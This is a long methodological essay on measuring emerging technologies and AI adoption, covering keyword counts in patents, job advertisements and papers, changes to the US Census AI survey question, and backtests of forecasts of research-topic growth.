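The Wikipedia filter separates technologies from other new phrases, such as "greenhouse gases" and "performance metrics". Pages about technologies tend to have sections with titles like "applications", "types" or "operation", while pages about problems or management methods tend to have sections on symptoms, causes or strategy. The filter keeps a phrase if its page has at least one section of the first kind and none of the second.

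Kalyani and colleagues define a phrase's emergence year as the first year in which it had reached 100 citation-weighted patents and then grew by at least 10% a year for five years. For machine learning, that year is 1994. Phrases with no such period of growth, including "diesel fuel" and "whey protein", mostly describe older technologies.

Two of these steps rely on hindsight. The citation totals run to 2018, and a technology that never caught on is less likely to have a detailed Wikipedia page. The list is useful for studying how successful technologies spread, but an analyst in 1994 could not have produced it.

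Kalyani and colleagues then searched for the phrases in two other collections. One holds roughly 200 million online job advertisements gathered by the company Burning Glass. Of those from 2010 to 2019, 51 million mention at least one of the technologies. The other holds transcripts of 321,373 earnings calls from 11,905 listed companies between 2002 and 2019. In these quarterly calls, executives present results and answer investors' questions.

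### How far the checks go

To check the Wikipedia filter, three trained research assistants classified 700 entries by hand. They agreed with the filter on 73% of the entries where they were reasonably confident. This rate alone doesn't show whether most disagreements came from the filter accepting phrases that aren't technologies or rejecting phrases that are.

A separate review gives a better idea of the first kind of error. Team members removed wrong matches, such as "programs running" for a type of virtualisation software, and phrases that don't describe a technology, such as "adverse event". They removed 63 (23%) of the 276 technologies that companies mentioned most often in earnings calls. This hardly changed the study's main results because they are averages over hundreds of technologies, but averaging doesn't reduce the effect of such errors when someone follows a single technology.

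The check on job advertisements gave better results. In a random sample of 1,000 that mentioned a technology, 91% of the mentions concerned a task of the job, such as entering data on a touch screen. This figure excludes the first and last 50 words of each advertisement, where employers describe themselves. With those words included, it was 80%, and 16% of the mentions were about the company. The same trimming is probably worthwhile for any count of technologies in job advertisements.

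A task can involve making a technology or using it, but only use is adoption. For example, an advertisement might seek an engineer to design virtual reality software or a cinema worker to sell tickets on a tablet. Kalyani and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of job by looking for phrases like "to design" within 15 words of the technology's name. In another hand check of 1,000 advertisements, this rule correctly identified 63.1% of the jobs in research, development and production and 68.1% of the jobs that involved use.

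Errors of this size can hide most of a trend. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 advertisements are for development jobs in one year, and 200 of 1,000 ten years later. With these error rates, the rule would count about 413 in the first year and 381 in the second, so a real fall of ten percentage points would look like a fall of about three.

Even with the rule's errors, the jobs it classified as using a technology spread across the United States about 2.6 times as fast as those it classified as developing or producing it. If the errors are random, the true difference is probably larger. At the average rate that Kalyani and colleagues estimate for all these jobs, a technology's jobs would take more than 50 years to be distributed across the country like jobs in general. That figure extrapolates well beyond their ten years of data, but it is a reason not to expect use to rise soon after research does.

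### Why two kinds of mention can agree without proving use

Technologies that executives discuss often in earnings calls also tend to appear often in job advertisements. Across the 1,286 technologies, the number of mentions in earnings calls explained 57% of the variation in the number of job advertisements, a correlation of about 0.75, with both counts on logarithmic scales.

| Earnings calls mentioning the technology | Average job advertisements | Average patents |
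|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 141,634 | 7,682 |
| 10 to 99 | 26,128 | 4,287 |
| Under 10 | 1,165 | 3,005 |

The last column is a warning for people who count research documents. Technologies in the top group have 122 times as many job advertisements as those in the bottom group, but only 2.6 times as many patents. This is partly because the citation filter had already removed phrases with few influential patents, which narrows the range of patent counts. When Kalyani and colleagues included those phrases, they found a strong correlation between citation-weighted patents and job advertisements. Patents therefore help predict later hiring, but the number of patents is a much weaker guide to employer demand among technologies that are already well established in patents.

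Agreement between earnings calls and job advertisements shows only that the same terms appear in both, and those terms may not name technologies. For example, "adverse event" can score high in both collections because drug companies discuss adverse events with investors and also hire people to record them.

Companies can also mention a technology in both earnings calls and job advertisements without using it much. Suppose a bank tells investors on a call that it is moving into blockchain and advertises for ten blockchain developers. Both counts rise. If the bank abandons the project a year later, neither count falls, because the call and the advertisements are already in the data. Kalyani and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know which advertised positions employers filled.

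For components, keyword counts err in the opposite direction and understate use. An employer who wants someone to use a smartphone doesn't mention the transistors inside it. NMOS transistors, an older type, are among the technologies mentioned in fewer than ten earnings calls, but that is weak evidence of how many are in use.

Finally, the 57% comes from comparing technologies with one another over the whole period. It doesn't show whether mentions of a single technology rise and fall together in the two sources, which an analyst following a trend would need to know.

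Kalyani and colleagues mainly use the calls to pick out technologies that matter to business, so none of this undermines their study. An analyst who wants proof of use needs at least one source that doesn't depend on how often people mention a technology by name, such as payments, machines installed or answers to a direct question about use.

The study also can't validate counts of keywords in papers, because it didn't use papers. Kalyani and colleagues wanted specific products, processes and techniques, and they regard science as a set of general principles. Patents suit this purpose because American law excludes abstract ideas and laws of nature and requires inventors to describe how to apply an invention. Papers have no such requirement, so their keywords are probably less closely connected with hiring. The researchers have published their dataset, so someone could test this by counting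 papers on the same 1,286 technologies and measuring how much of the variation in job advertisements those counts explain.

### Dutch work teams and the case against print counts

Researchers who study management ideas have argued for decades about what they can learn from counting articles. They call articles about an idea "print-media traces" and use them much as technology analysts use papers.

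Article counts can mislead, as they did for self-directed work teams, in which employees organise their own work with little direction from a manager. *Self-directed Work Teams as a Management Fashion* (2005) followed Dutch print articles about such teams and found that the topic was popular only briefly, in the 1990s. Yet the available data on actual teamwork suggested that teams were becoming an established practice. A Dutch manager who judged by the articles would have dropped the idea while other organisations were getting used to it.

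This is the opposite of what happened with quality circles in the United States, where articles and use declined together. However, the Dutch evidence on use is weaker than the evidence on articles. *Trends in the prevalence of self-managing teams in the Netherlands and Flanders* (2010) examined six surveys but could draw no firm conclusion about the trend because their designs differed too much. It cautiously concluded that a large minority of organisations seemed to use such teams. The case therefore shows that a practice can remain common after writers lose interest in it, but it is uncertain whether use was still growing.

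*The reception pattern of the balanced scorecard* (Braam, Heusinkveld and colleagues, 2002) gives arguments for and against print counts. In favour of the counts, databases make articles easy to collect, and articles preserve the opinions held when they were written, whereas managers surveyed about the past may remember it in light of later events. Articles also show how people in different professions interpreted an idea, which a yes-or-no question can't do.

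Critics mainly object that keyword counts show only what people write. A typical count rises fast and then fades, which suggests that little is left of the idea in practice, even though the analyst has not studied practice. People can also use a name for things that have little to do with the original idea. Popular management ideas tend to be vague, because vagueness lets more people see a use for them, and a consultant can then sell almost any service under a popular label.

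Surveys don't solve this problem. Braam and colleagues point out that managers may truthfully say they use "total quality management" while doing very different things. The researchers therefore combined several sources in their study of the balanced scorecard, a method for judging a company by more than its financial results. They collected 244 articles from 1992 to 2000, interviewed eleven professors, consultants and company staff, and drew on two surveys and a case study of an insurance firm. The articles became common only after 1995 and their number had not fallen by 2000, so a count alone could not have shown whether the method was a passing fashion.

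Two members of the team, Jos Benders and Stefan Heusinkveld, later wrote an article on the subject with Nijholt, *Using Print Media Indicators in Management Fashion Research* (2007).

The argument applies less strongly to physical technologies such as solar panels, because people can count how many are installed. Artificial intelligence is closer to a management idea, since "using AI" can mean anything from asking a chatbot to draft one email to running a factory with it.

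### Official figures on business use of AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that around 20,000 replied each time in late 2025. The survey is nationally representative, but the Bureau has changed the AI question twice.

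*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the three versions. The table combines them with early results from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) and later results from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that follows the Census series.

| Period | What the business used in the last two weeks | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
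| September 2023 to late 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| November 3, 2025 to October 4, 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| October 5 to November 1, 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The reported rate nearly doubled when the survey question changed in November 2025. A law firm that used AI to write its advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, even if its use of AI had stayed the same. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, a government shutdown also stopped data collection from October 1 to November 13, around the time of the change, so nobody can measure exactly how much of the increase was real growth.

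The effect also varied by industry. Allen found that reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services between the last figures under the old question and the first under the new one. It is more likely that many manufacturers were using AI in their offices, which the old question left out, than that factories had suddenly taken it up.

The second change is relabelling by government order. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Census Bureau reworded its question for the collection that began on October 19. The rewording has had no visible effect on the survey results so far. With 20,000 replies, chance alone can move a figure near 25% by about 0.6 points in either direction, so 24.6%, 24.2% and 25.0% are close to what would be expected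 if the wording had not changed. Two surveys are too few to rule out a small effect. However, a count of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in federal documents could fall sharply while the government's use of the technology kept growing.

One way to handle such breaks is to measure growth within each version of the question and multiply the results. The rate grew about 2.7-fold under the first wording and 1.42-fold under the second, or roughly 3.8-fold overall from September 2023 to early October 2026. Dividing 24.6% by 3.7% gives 6.6-fold, which is far too high because it counts the change of question as growth. The 3.8-fold figure leaves out any growth during the gap and depends on the assumption that use in production and use in other functions grow at similar rates.

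The survey's estimates are less reliable for small groups of companies than for all companies together. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling at companies with at least 250 employees. Willison puts the apparent fall at about two percentage points, from 14% to 12%. These companies give about 440 replies per survey, or about 2% of the total, so the margin of error for a single survey is around three points. Under the broader question, their reported use rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

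### Why surveys of AI use disagree

Allen compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. In a survey of executives, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce.

The last figure is higher partly because firms with more employees are more likely to use AI. Suppose nine firms with ten employees each don't use AI, and a tenth firm with 910 employees does. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of employees work for a firm that uses it. Allen thinks differences in samples and in what each survey counts probably explain most of the gap.

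Census Bureau data suggest that weighting explains less than this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) calculates from the Bureau's survey for November 2025 to January 2026 that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' figure. Allen mentions several possible explanations for the other 46. Businesses may take the Census question to mean substantial use, about a tenth of respondents say they don't know, and senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

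Adoption rates also don't show how much people use AI. In the survey of individuals, 41% used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. A high adoption rate is therefore weak evidence of economic effect, at least for the years before 2026.

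A better survey would ask how intensively firms use a technology, as well as whether they use it. The British government's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) has separate sections on the percentage of staff using AI, how often firms use it and how much they spend.

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. TechInformed describes a working paper in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared these expectations with later use. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI, and slightly more than 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. These last two shares are close, though firms that started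 using AI unexpectedly may have offset others that expected to use it and didn't.

### AI papers and AI use in the same year

Khanbayov and Kurban counted AI papers at five conferences up to 2025, so the fairest comparison is with growth in use around 2025.

| Measure | Period | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at five leading AI conferences | 2024 to 2025 | about 14,300 → 19,800 | 38% |
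| US businesses using AI to produce goods or services | Year to September 2025 | about 5.7% → 9.6% | 68% |
| US workers using generative AI at work | Year to November 2025 | 31.0% → 40.7% | 31% |

Research attention and use both grew, but whether use grew faster depends on the measure of use. Business use started from a low base, and use by workers rose by more than twice as many percentage points as business use.

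The share of businesses using AI also can't exceed 100%, while the number of papers has no fixed limit. Once nearly every business uses AI, growth in that share will fall toward zero even if each business uses ten times as much AI as before. The number of papers may then appear to be growing faster than use. Measures such as hours of use or spending would avoid that problem.

Researchers' choice of topics also affects the comparison. Papers on language models have increased far faster since 2022 than any of these measures of use, but many of those papers deal with problems that businesses never encounter, so the gap is not a measure of hype.

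### Combining the two trends

Before combining a trend in papers with a trend in use, the analyst should check that both describe the same technology and that neither is affected by a change in wording or coverage. They should also cover the same places, or the analyst should state the difference. For example, the AI conferences accept papers from all over the world, while the Census Bureau surveys only American businesses. If the uncertainty range for either trend includes zero change, the technology doesn't yet belong in any cell of the table below.

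When the number of papers on a technology rises this year, the additional papers may concern versions that firms will adopt in ten years, while this year's use reflects much older research. An analyst can therefore compare keyword counts with use one, three and five years later, and report all the results instead of only the one that fits best.

The examples in the bottom row use articles about management methods in place of research papers.

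| | Use rising | Use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Papers rising** | AI in the United States in 2025. Next check: how many hours people use it and what firms gain from it. | An invented case: farmers give up a pesticide after a ban, while chemists publish more and more about its residues. Next check: whether the papers try to improve the technology or study its harms. |
| **Papers falling** | Dutch self-managing teams after the 1990s, although the surveys leave the trend in use uncertain. Next check: a survey that repeats the same question over several years. | American quality circles in the mid-1980s. Next check: whether former users do the same task another way or under another name. |

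## Testing whether keyword trends predict later growth

Comparing papers with current use shows how attention and adoption have changed so far. A ministry deciding what to fund also wants to know whether a technology that is rising in the literature today will keep growing. Researchers study this with backtests, in which they make forecasts from the data available in an earlier year and score them against what happened later.

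### Setting up a fair backtest

Before looking at outcomes, the analyst has to fix the forecast date, the list of candidates, the rule for success and the comparison with chance. Otherwise the analyst can easily adjust one of them, even without meaning to, until the method looks good.

Gracia fixed all four for a test on PubMed, the biomedical database. Every forecast dates from 30 June of a year between 2017 and 2022. Each method picks twenty topics a year, 120 in total, so no method can improve its chances by submitting a longer list. The scoring rule, where Y is the year of the forecast, is:

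tripled = papers in year Y + 3 ≥ 3 × papers in year Y − 1, and at least 100 papers

shrank = papers in year Y + 3 ≤ 0.7 × papers in year Y − 1

For a forecast from June 2017, the rule compares 2020 with 2016. Picks that meet neither condition don't count for or against the method. Tripling is a demanding requirement, since the median topic grew by 18% and only 1.4% of topics met the first condition, while 9.4% met the second.

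A method should be compared with random picks from the same candidates it chooses from. In Gracia's data, 120 random picks from all topics include an average of 1.8 that tripled, while 120 from a preselected group of promising topics include 26.7. Suppose a method picks 120 topics from the preselected group and finds 30 that tripled. That is almost 17 times the average for random picks from all topics, but nearly all of the method's success comes from the preselection.

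Information from after the forecast date can also leak into a test. Gracia tested a new version of a program on forecasts for 2021 while it had access to paper counts up to 2025, including the decline in COVID-19 research. Without the later counts, the new version did far worse than the old one. A little later information can leak into even a careful test, because today's copy of a database contains records that its staff added or corrected after the forecast date.

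Trying many methods and reporting only the best one also exaggerates success. Gracia tried 262 statistics and 1,320 pairs of them, then measured how well the best would do by luck. To do this, Gracia shuffled the outcomes among the topics 20,000 times and kept the best method each time. The best result from luck was 47 successes out of 120, compared with 26.7 for an average random list. A researcher who searched that widely and reported 45 successes would therefore not have shown that the method worked better than chance. The usual safeguard is to choose the method using one set of years and test it on later ones.

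### Four criteria for AI topics

Khanbayov and Kurban ran a backtest on the five AI conferences they studied to test whether topics that suddenly become popular can be recognised beforehand. They flagged every topic that met four criteria in 2022.

| Criterion | What a topic needed |
|---|---|
| Recency | It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years |
| Acceleration | Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years |
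| Spread | It appeared at three or more of the five conferences |
| Size | It had between 5 and 300 papers that year |

A topic "exploded" if its best year from 2023 to 2025 had at least three times as many papers as 2022. The test covered the 223 topics with ten or more papers in 2022.

| | Exploded | Did not explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
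| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 71 topics the criteria picked, 19 exploded, so precision is 27%. Recall is 63%, because 30 topics exploded in all. The base rate is 30 out of 223, or 13.5%, so 71 random picks would include about 9.6 topics that exploded, about half as many as the criteria found. If the topics were independent of one another, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, though with a sample this small the true precision could be anywhere from 18% to 38%.

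However, the topics may not be independent. The paper's popularity ranking lists "diffusion model" and "diffusion models" separately, and if the test did too, one development could count as two of the 19 hits. Khanbayov and Kurban name several of the misses and false alarms but do not list the hits.

The missed topics include interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), whose count rose 4.4-fold, and generative models, whose count rose 4.8-fold. Both had appeared in the data before 2020, so the recency criterion excluded them. A method with this criterion cannot detect an old topic that starts growing again, as neural networks have done.

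More seriously, the success rule does not adjust for the growth of the conferences, although Khanbayov and Kurban write that comparing a topic with its own 2022 count avoids dependence on the growth of the field. The corpus grew 2.27-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic whose paper count tripled over that period increased its share only 1.3-fold. To triple its share, it would have needed 6.8 times as many papers as in 2022.

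Small topics could also "explode" by chance. A topic with 10 papers in 2022 that grew at the same rate as the conferences would have about 23 in 2025, and random variation alone would lift it to 30 about 8% of the time. Some of the false alarms also look different when measured by share of papers. Contrastive learning, a way of training models by comparing similar and dissimilar examples, peaked at 2.1 times its 2022 count. If that peak came in 2025, the topic was losing share, because the conferences had grown about 2.3 times.

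The test is also not fully independent of its outcomes. Khanbayov and Kurban set the numerical thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, but they chose the four criteria after examining five famous cases: transformers, diffusion models, large language models, neural radiance fields and 3D Gaussian splatting. Most of these surged between 2023 and 2025, the same period the test used for its outcomes. Gaussian splatting did not appear as a topic at CVPR until 2024, so nobody working only with data up to 2021 could have used it to choose criteria. The criteria might have been the same without these cases, but the test can't show that.

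The test also doesn't compare the method with a simpler one. Flagging every topic that had grown 2.5-fold in a year might have worked just as well, in which case the other three criteria would add nothing. The labels and counts are public, so other researchers could check this and rescore the test by share.

The criteria flag 126 topics when applied to 2025. If precision stays at 27%, about 34 of them will explode. Khanbayov and Kurban single out several for 2026 to 2028, including reasoning, AI agents, world models and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering. They expect papers on reasoning to reach at least 500 a year, up from 216 in 2025, but their own rule would require 648 for an explosion. Anyone scoring the forecasts later will have to choose between the two standards.

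### Public methods on PubMed

Gracia applied three simple methods to all topics in PubMed, without adjusting the methods to the data. The first picked the topics with the most papers in the previous year, the second picked those with the highest growth ratio, and the third used Kleinberg's method to pick those with the strongest bursts.

| Method | Tripled, out of 120 picks | Shrank, out of 120 picks |
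|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Raw volume | 0 | 5 |
| Growth ratio | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Burst detection found 25 times as many topics that went on to triple as random picks did. A recent sharp rise therefore helps predict growth over the next three years, at least in biomedicine. Part of this success may come from avoiding large, stable topics, which almost never triple. Comparing bursts with random picks from small, growing topics would show how much the method itself contributes, but Gracia does not publish such a comparison.

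The growth ratio also picked many topics that tripled, but more than twice as many of its picks shrank, probably because of small numbers again. Burst detection is less vulnerable to this problem because it measures how unlikely a year's count is, and a high ratio between two tiny counts is not very unlikely.

None of the topics picked by raw volume tripled. They shrank about half as often as randomly picked topics (5 versus 10.3), which might mean that large topics are less likely to decline. However, the difference could easily be luck, especially since many of the largest topics are the same every year.

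These tests support forecasts of decline even less than forecasts of growth. Ten of the topics picked for a burst shrank, about as many as expected by chance. An analyst who sees a burst can therefore say that the topic is more likely than others to triple, but not that it is less likely to shrink. None of the three methods forecasts declines, and Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria flag only growth. Testing forecasts of decline would require picking the topics whose counts had fallen most and checking whether they kept falling more often than others.

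The pandemic also affected the figures. Only 3.6% of topics shrank after the 2017 forecasts, but 15.8% did after the 2022 forecasts, when COVID-19 research was winding down. Outsiders cannot yet repeat the calculation because the counts come from an internal file. Gracia plans to release software that includes burst detection as an open reference method.

### A commercial detector with sealed forecasts

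Gracia's main contribution is the design of the test, but the paper also applies it to a detector whose lists the company Loxyn sells. Of the detector's 120 picks for 2017 to 2022, 85 tripled and 3 shrank. With random picks from the same candidates, 26.7 tripled and 15.1 shrank on average. This would be remarkable if it held for future years.

There are good reasons to treat the detector as unproven. Gracia, who has a financial interest in Loxyn, developed it over months on these same years, knowing the outcomes. The rule for selecting candidates, which is part of the secret design, accounts for much of the detector's performance by raising the proportion of topics that triple from 1.4% to about 22%. Two implementations of the same design also produced lists that differed in seventeen names, although they found the same number of tripling topics.

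Unusually, the study includes forecasts that nobody can score yet. Gracia compiled six lists of twenty topics, computed a fingerprint of each file (a code that changes if anyone alters the file), and recorded proof of the date in the Bitcoin blockchain. The lists will stay secret until their outcomes are known. Five are due to be scored in early 2029 and the sixth in early 2030.

Only two of the six lists, one for each date, use exactly the program behind the published result. About 14 of the 20 topics on each of these two lists should triple if that result was sound, but closer to four or five if it came from fitting the past. Twenty topics is a small sample, but it is enough to distinguish these possibilities, since 14 out of 20 gives a 95% interval of 48% to 85%. The list for 2030 is the cleaner test because Gracia sealed it three months after its forecast date. Gracia sealed the other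 list fifteen months after its forecast date, having already read the literature of 2025.

### A threshold from weather forecasting

FUSE, the US intelligence programme that also led to the emergence score, struggled to decide how accurate a forecast of emerging research had to be. It ran from 2011 to 2017 under IARPA, the agency that funds research for the intelligence services. Its teams tried many measures, but changes in small counts dominated growth rates, and information from the future leaked into the data. After consulting potential users, the programme settled on a comparison with storm forecasts, which many people understand intuitively.

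Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, explain the resulting threshold. A good three-day forecast of a major storm is right about one time in three, and forecasters miss about half of the storms that occur. Meteorologists combine the two in one number:

critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

For every hit, such a forecaster has two false alarms and one miss, so the index is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 1), or 25%. The index leaves out candidates that the forecaster correctly ignored. This is useful when successes are rare, because a method that flags nothing would otherwise look very accurate.

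Klavans and colleagues used citations rather than keyword counts, dividing tens of millions of papers in Scopus into about 100,000 research communities, each working on a specific problem. They defined a community's growth as exceptional if its share of all papers rose by at least 8% a year from its previous peak to a date three years after the forecast. To predict this growth, they combined four indicators: how recently the community had reached its peak share, how young its papers were, whether it had begun to cite newer work, and how many papers it had in leading journals. The age of the papers received the most weight.

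The method exceeded the 25% threshold in six of nine broad fields of science and in 10 of 11 disciplines within computing. This is better evidence than a handful of case studies because the test includes all communities above a minimum size, whether or not they grew. But when Klavans and colleagues included communities with fewer than 20 papers a year, the index was below 25% in every year they tested.

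Much of the predictive power seems to come from momentum. Their figures for 2013 allow a comparison with a rule that flags every community currently at its peak share. Among communities with at least 20 papers, this rule flags 5,397, including 967 of the 1,177 that went on to exceptional growth. Its index is 967 ÷ (5,397 + 1,177 − 967), or 17%. For 2015, with a newer set of communities, it is 22%. The full method therefore improves on a rule that was already fairly close to the threshold.

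The test also gave the method some help by using information a real forecaster would not have. The number of forecasts was 1.5 times the number of communities that later had exceptional growth, and for most years, later citations had helped sort the papers into communities. Only the 2013 and 2014 forecasts in the older set did not rely on later citations, but Klavans and colleagues fitted the weights of their indicators on those two years. With four weights and more than 160,000 cases, though, overfitting is a minor concern.

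They also published ten communities that they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and promised to score them once data for 2021 were available. Gracia looked for the score but did not find it. *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) continues the work. It covers 20,747 communities, adds a four-year horizon and contains 81 candidate indicators. Having so many indicators makes the test on later years more important.

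A method at the threshold still produces mostly false positives. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* used the same approach on 55,975 communities and forecast extreme growth for 3–4% of them, or roughly 1,700 to 2,200. If one forecast in three is right, between 1,100 and 1,500 of those communities will not achieve extreme growth.

The index for Khanbayov and Kurban's test is 19 ÷ (19 + 52 + 11), or 23%. This does not show that their criteria are almost as good as the method that passed the threshold.

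| | Khanbayov and Kurban | Klavans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they forecast | Topic labels at five AI conferences | Communities of papers across all of science |
| What counts as success | Three times as many papers in the best of three years | A share that grows by 8% a year for at least three years |
| Candidates that succeeded | 13.5% | About 4% to 6% |
| Index from flagging every candidate | 13.5% | About 4% to 6% |
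| Index achieved | 23% | Over 25% in six of nine fields |

The last two rows account for most of the difference. A forecaster who flags everything has no misses, so the index equals the base rate. The AI criteria scored 1.7 times the base rate, while an index of 25% is at least four times the base rate in the larger test. The success rules are similar, although they look different. A share that rises 8% a year for three years grows 1.26-fold, and a topic whose count tripled at the AI conferences by 2025 increased its share 1.32-fold.

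### Do emergence scores predict growth?

The emergence score is meant to pick out terms that researchers will use more in the next few years. Liu and Porter tested it in non-linear programming, nano-enabled drug delivery and dye-sensitised solar cells, scoring terms from 2003 to 2012 and following them from 2013 to 2015.

| Field | Flagged terms | Appeared in more papers | Gained share |
|---|---|---|---|
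| Non-linear programming | 56 | 57% | 39% |
| Drug delivery | 605 | 93% | 57% |
| Solar cells | 204 | 83% | 53% |

Gaining share is the stricter test. A little over half of the flagged terms passed it in the two fast-growing fields, and fewer than half passed it in non-linear programming, which was growing slowly.

Whether that is good depends on how the other terms did. Liu and Porter give the average number of papers per term before and after 2012 for terms with different scores. All these terms had passed the tests for novelty, growth and use by several organisations. The growth rates below are calculated from those averages.

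| Field | Score below 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1.77 | Flagged (over 1.77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear programming | 25% | 0% | 5% | 14% |
| Drug delivery | 43% | 37% | 50% | 35% |
| Solar cells | 16% | 36% | 34% | 71% |

In solar cells, the flagged terms clearly grew fastest. In drug delivery and non-linear programming, they grew more slowly than terms with negative scores, whose recent trend had been downward. The drug delivery result is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives a conflicting figure of 64% for the flagged terms' growth. There is no such conflict for non-linear programming.

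Liu and Porter chose the threshold of 1.77 partly because terms above it later appear in many more papers than lower-scoring terms. However, those terms had also appeared in many more papers beforehand. In drug delivery, for instance, terms above the threshold averaged 44 papers each before 2012, while terms with negative scores averaged 8. The score is therefore better at finding terms that are already prominent than at finding those that will grow fastest.

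The low-scoring terms recovered because the formula gives the last few years a lot of weight, so one unusually poor year can push a term's score below zero before its count returns to normal. Similarly, one unusually good year can give a term a high score before its count falls back.

Some of the test's results support the score. In all three fields, new authors and organisations joined work on flagged terms at a higher rate than they joined other work. But the three-year follow-up was too short to show whether this lasted.

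### Forecasting before the count rises

All of these methods work only on terms that already appear in a fair number of papers, so an analyst who wants an earlier warning needs another signal.

Gracia describes AUGUR, a program that Salatino, Osborne and Motta presented in 2018 to predict new computer science topics before they have names. It searches for groups of existing topics that researchers are combining at an increasing pace, and treats each group as likely to produce a new topic. The developers checked whether these groups matched topics that reached five papers within the next two years, using 1,408 topics from 2000 to 2011. AUGUR beat four alternative methods, with precision of up to 86% and recall of up to 76%.

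However, reaching five papers is much easier than tripling or gaining share, so a topic can count as a success and then stop growing. Scores were also lower for more recent years. The developers attribute this to topics that had not yet reached five papers in their reference list, which is plausible, but it also means that the best scores come from the earliest years.

Grants might also give an earlier signal, since funders pay for research before anyone publishes it. Gracia searched the grant texts of eight funders for topic names. Of the 63 topics that the commercial detector picked and that later tripled, 56 had appeared in a US National Institutes of Health grant before the detector listed them, typically almost five years before. But the agency funds so much research that this was little help in choosing among topics. Of the candidates it had funded, 20.8% tripled, compared with 20.2%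 of all candidates. The search required the exact name, so it missed grants that described a topic in other words.

Lu, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics*, examined whether a topic's later popularity depends on what kind of topic it is. They counted the papers published through 2019 under each of 1,279 subject headings that the National Library of Medicine had added between 2001 and 2010. Unlike most studies of emerging topics, theirs included headings that never caught on. They also removed headings that only renamed older ones. Topics with clinical uses tended to become more popular, and popularity also varied with the subject category and the presence of narrower headings.

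The finding about clinical use may be partly circular. Lu and colleagues classed a topic as clinical if at least one paper under its heading reported a clinical trial. A heading with 5,000 papers is more likely to include a trial than one with 10, so some topics could be labelled clinical because they became popular. Counting only trials from before the forecast date would solve this.

More recently, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested in *BackTrend* whether language models can recognise early signs. They gave seven AI systems the name of an established AI topic and asked which little-known research directions from 2019 to 2023 had led up to it. For the topic of large language models, one correct answer is letting a model retrieve documents. The reference list contains 66 such directions for 25 topics. Each direction started small, grew until 2023 and grew again in 2024, and was confirmed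 by two AI researchers on the team. To avoid mistaking a change of name for a decline, the team measured growth in 2024 by citations to the earlier papers instead of by wording.

The systems did poorly. The best one scored 10.1% on F1, a measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high, and its first ten suggestions per topic covered 18.5% of the reference list. Many wrong answers were close, giving a neighbouring problem or too broad a description. Two people judged 100 of the unmatched suggestions, and one found 57% plausible and the other 49%, so the reference list is incomplete and the scores are probably too low. However, some systems were trained on texts written after 2023, which should have made the task easier. The best system dates from May 2025, so newer ones may do better.

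BackTrend starts from topics that succeeded, so it cannot show how often a system would raise a false alarm over a topic that failed. It also illustrates how loosely people use the word "emerging", since its 25 "mature" topics are a list that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes for policymakers as weak signals.

PreScience, a 2026 forecasting benchmark by Ajith and colleagues, also uses a strict cut-off date. Gracia classes it as a retrospective test because its outcomes had already happened when the team assembled it.

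### Later papers are not later use

Nearly every test so far has checked forecasts of publications against later publications. Depending on the test, success meant more papers, a larger share of papers, or a new topic reaching five papers. These tests don't show that keyword trends predict which technologies firms, hospitals or households will adopt. The number of papers on a topic can triple because researchers have discovered a serious flaw in a technology, or because a new name has caught on.

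Some research uses an outcome other than paper counts. According to Gracia, a 2025 study by the US National Institutes of Health found that a certain pattern of citations appeared on average more than five years before 21 prize-winning biomedical breakthroughs. Prizes are a better sign of scientific importance than paper counts, but neither measures adoption. The study started from the winners, so it cannot show how often the same pattern appeared without a breakthrough following.

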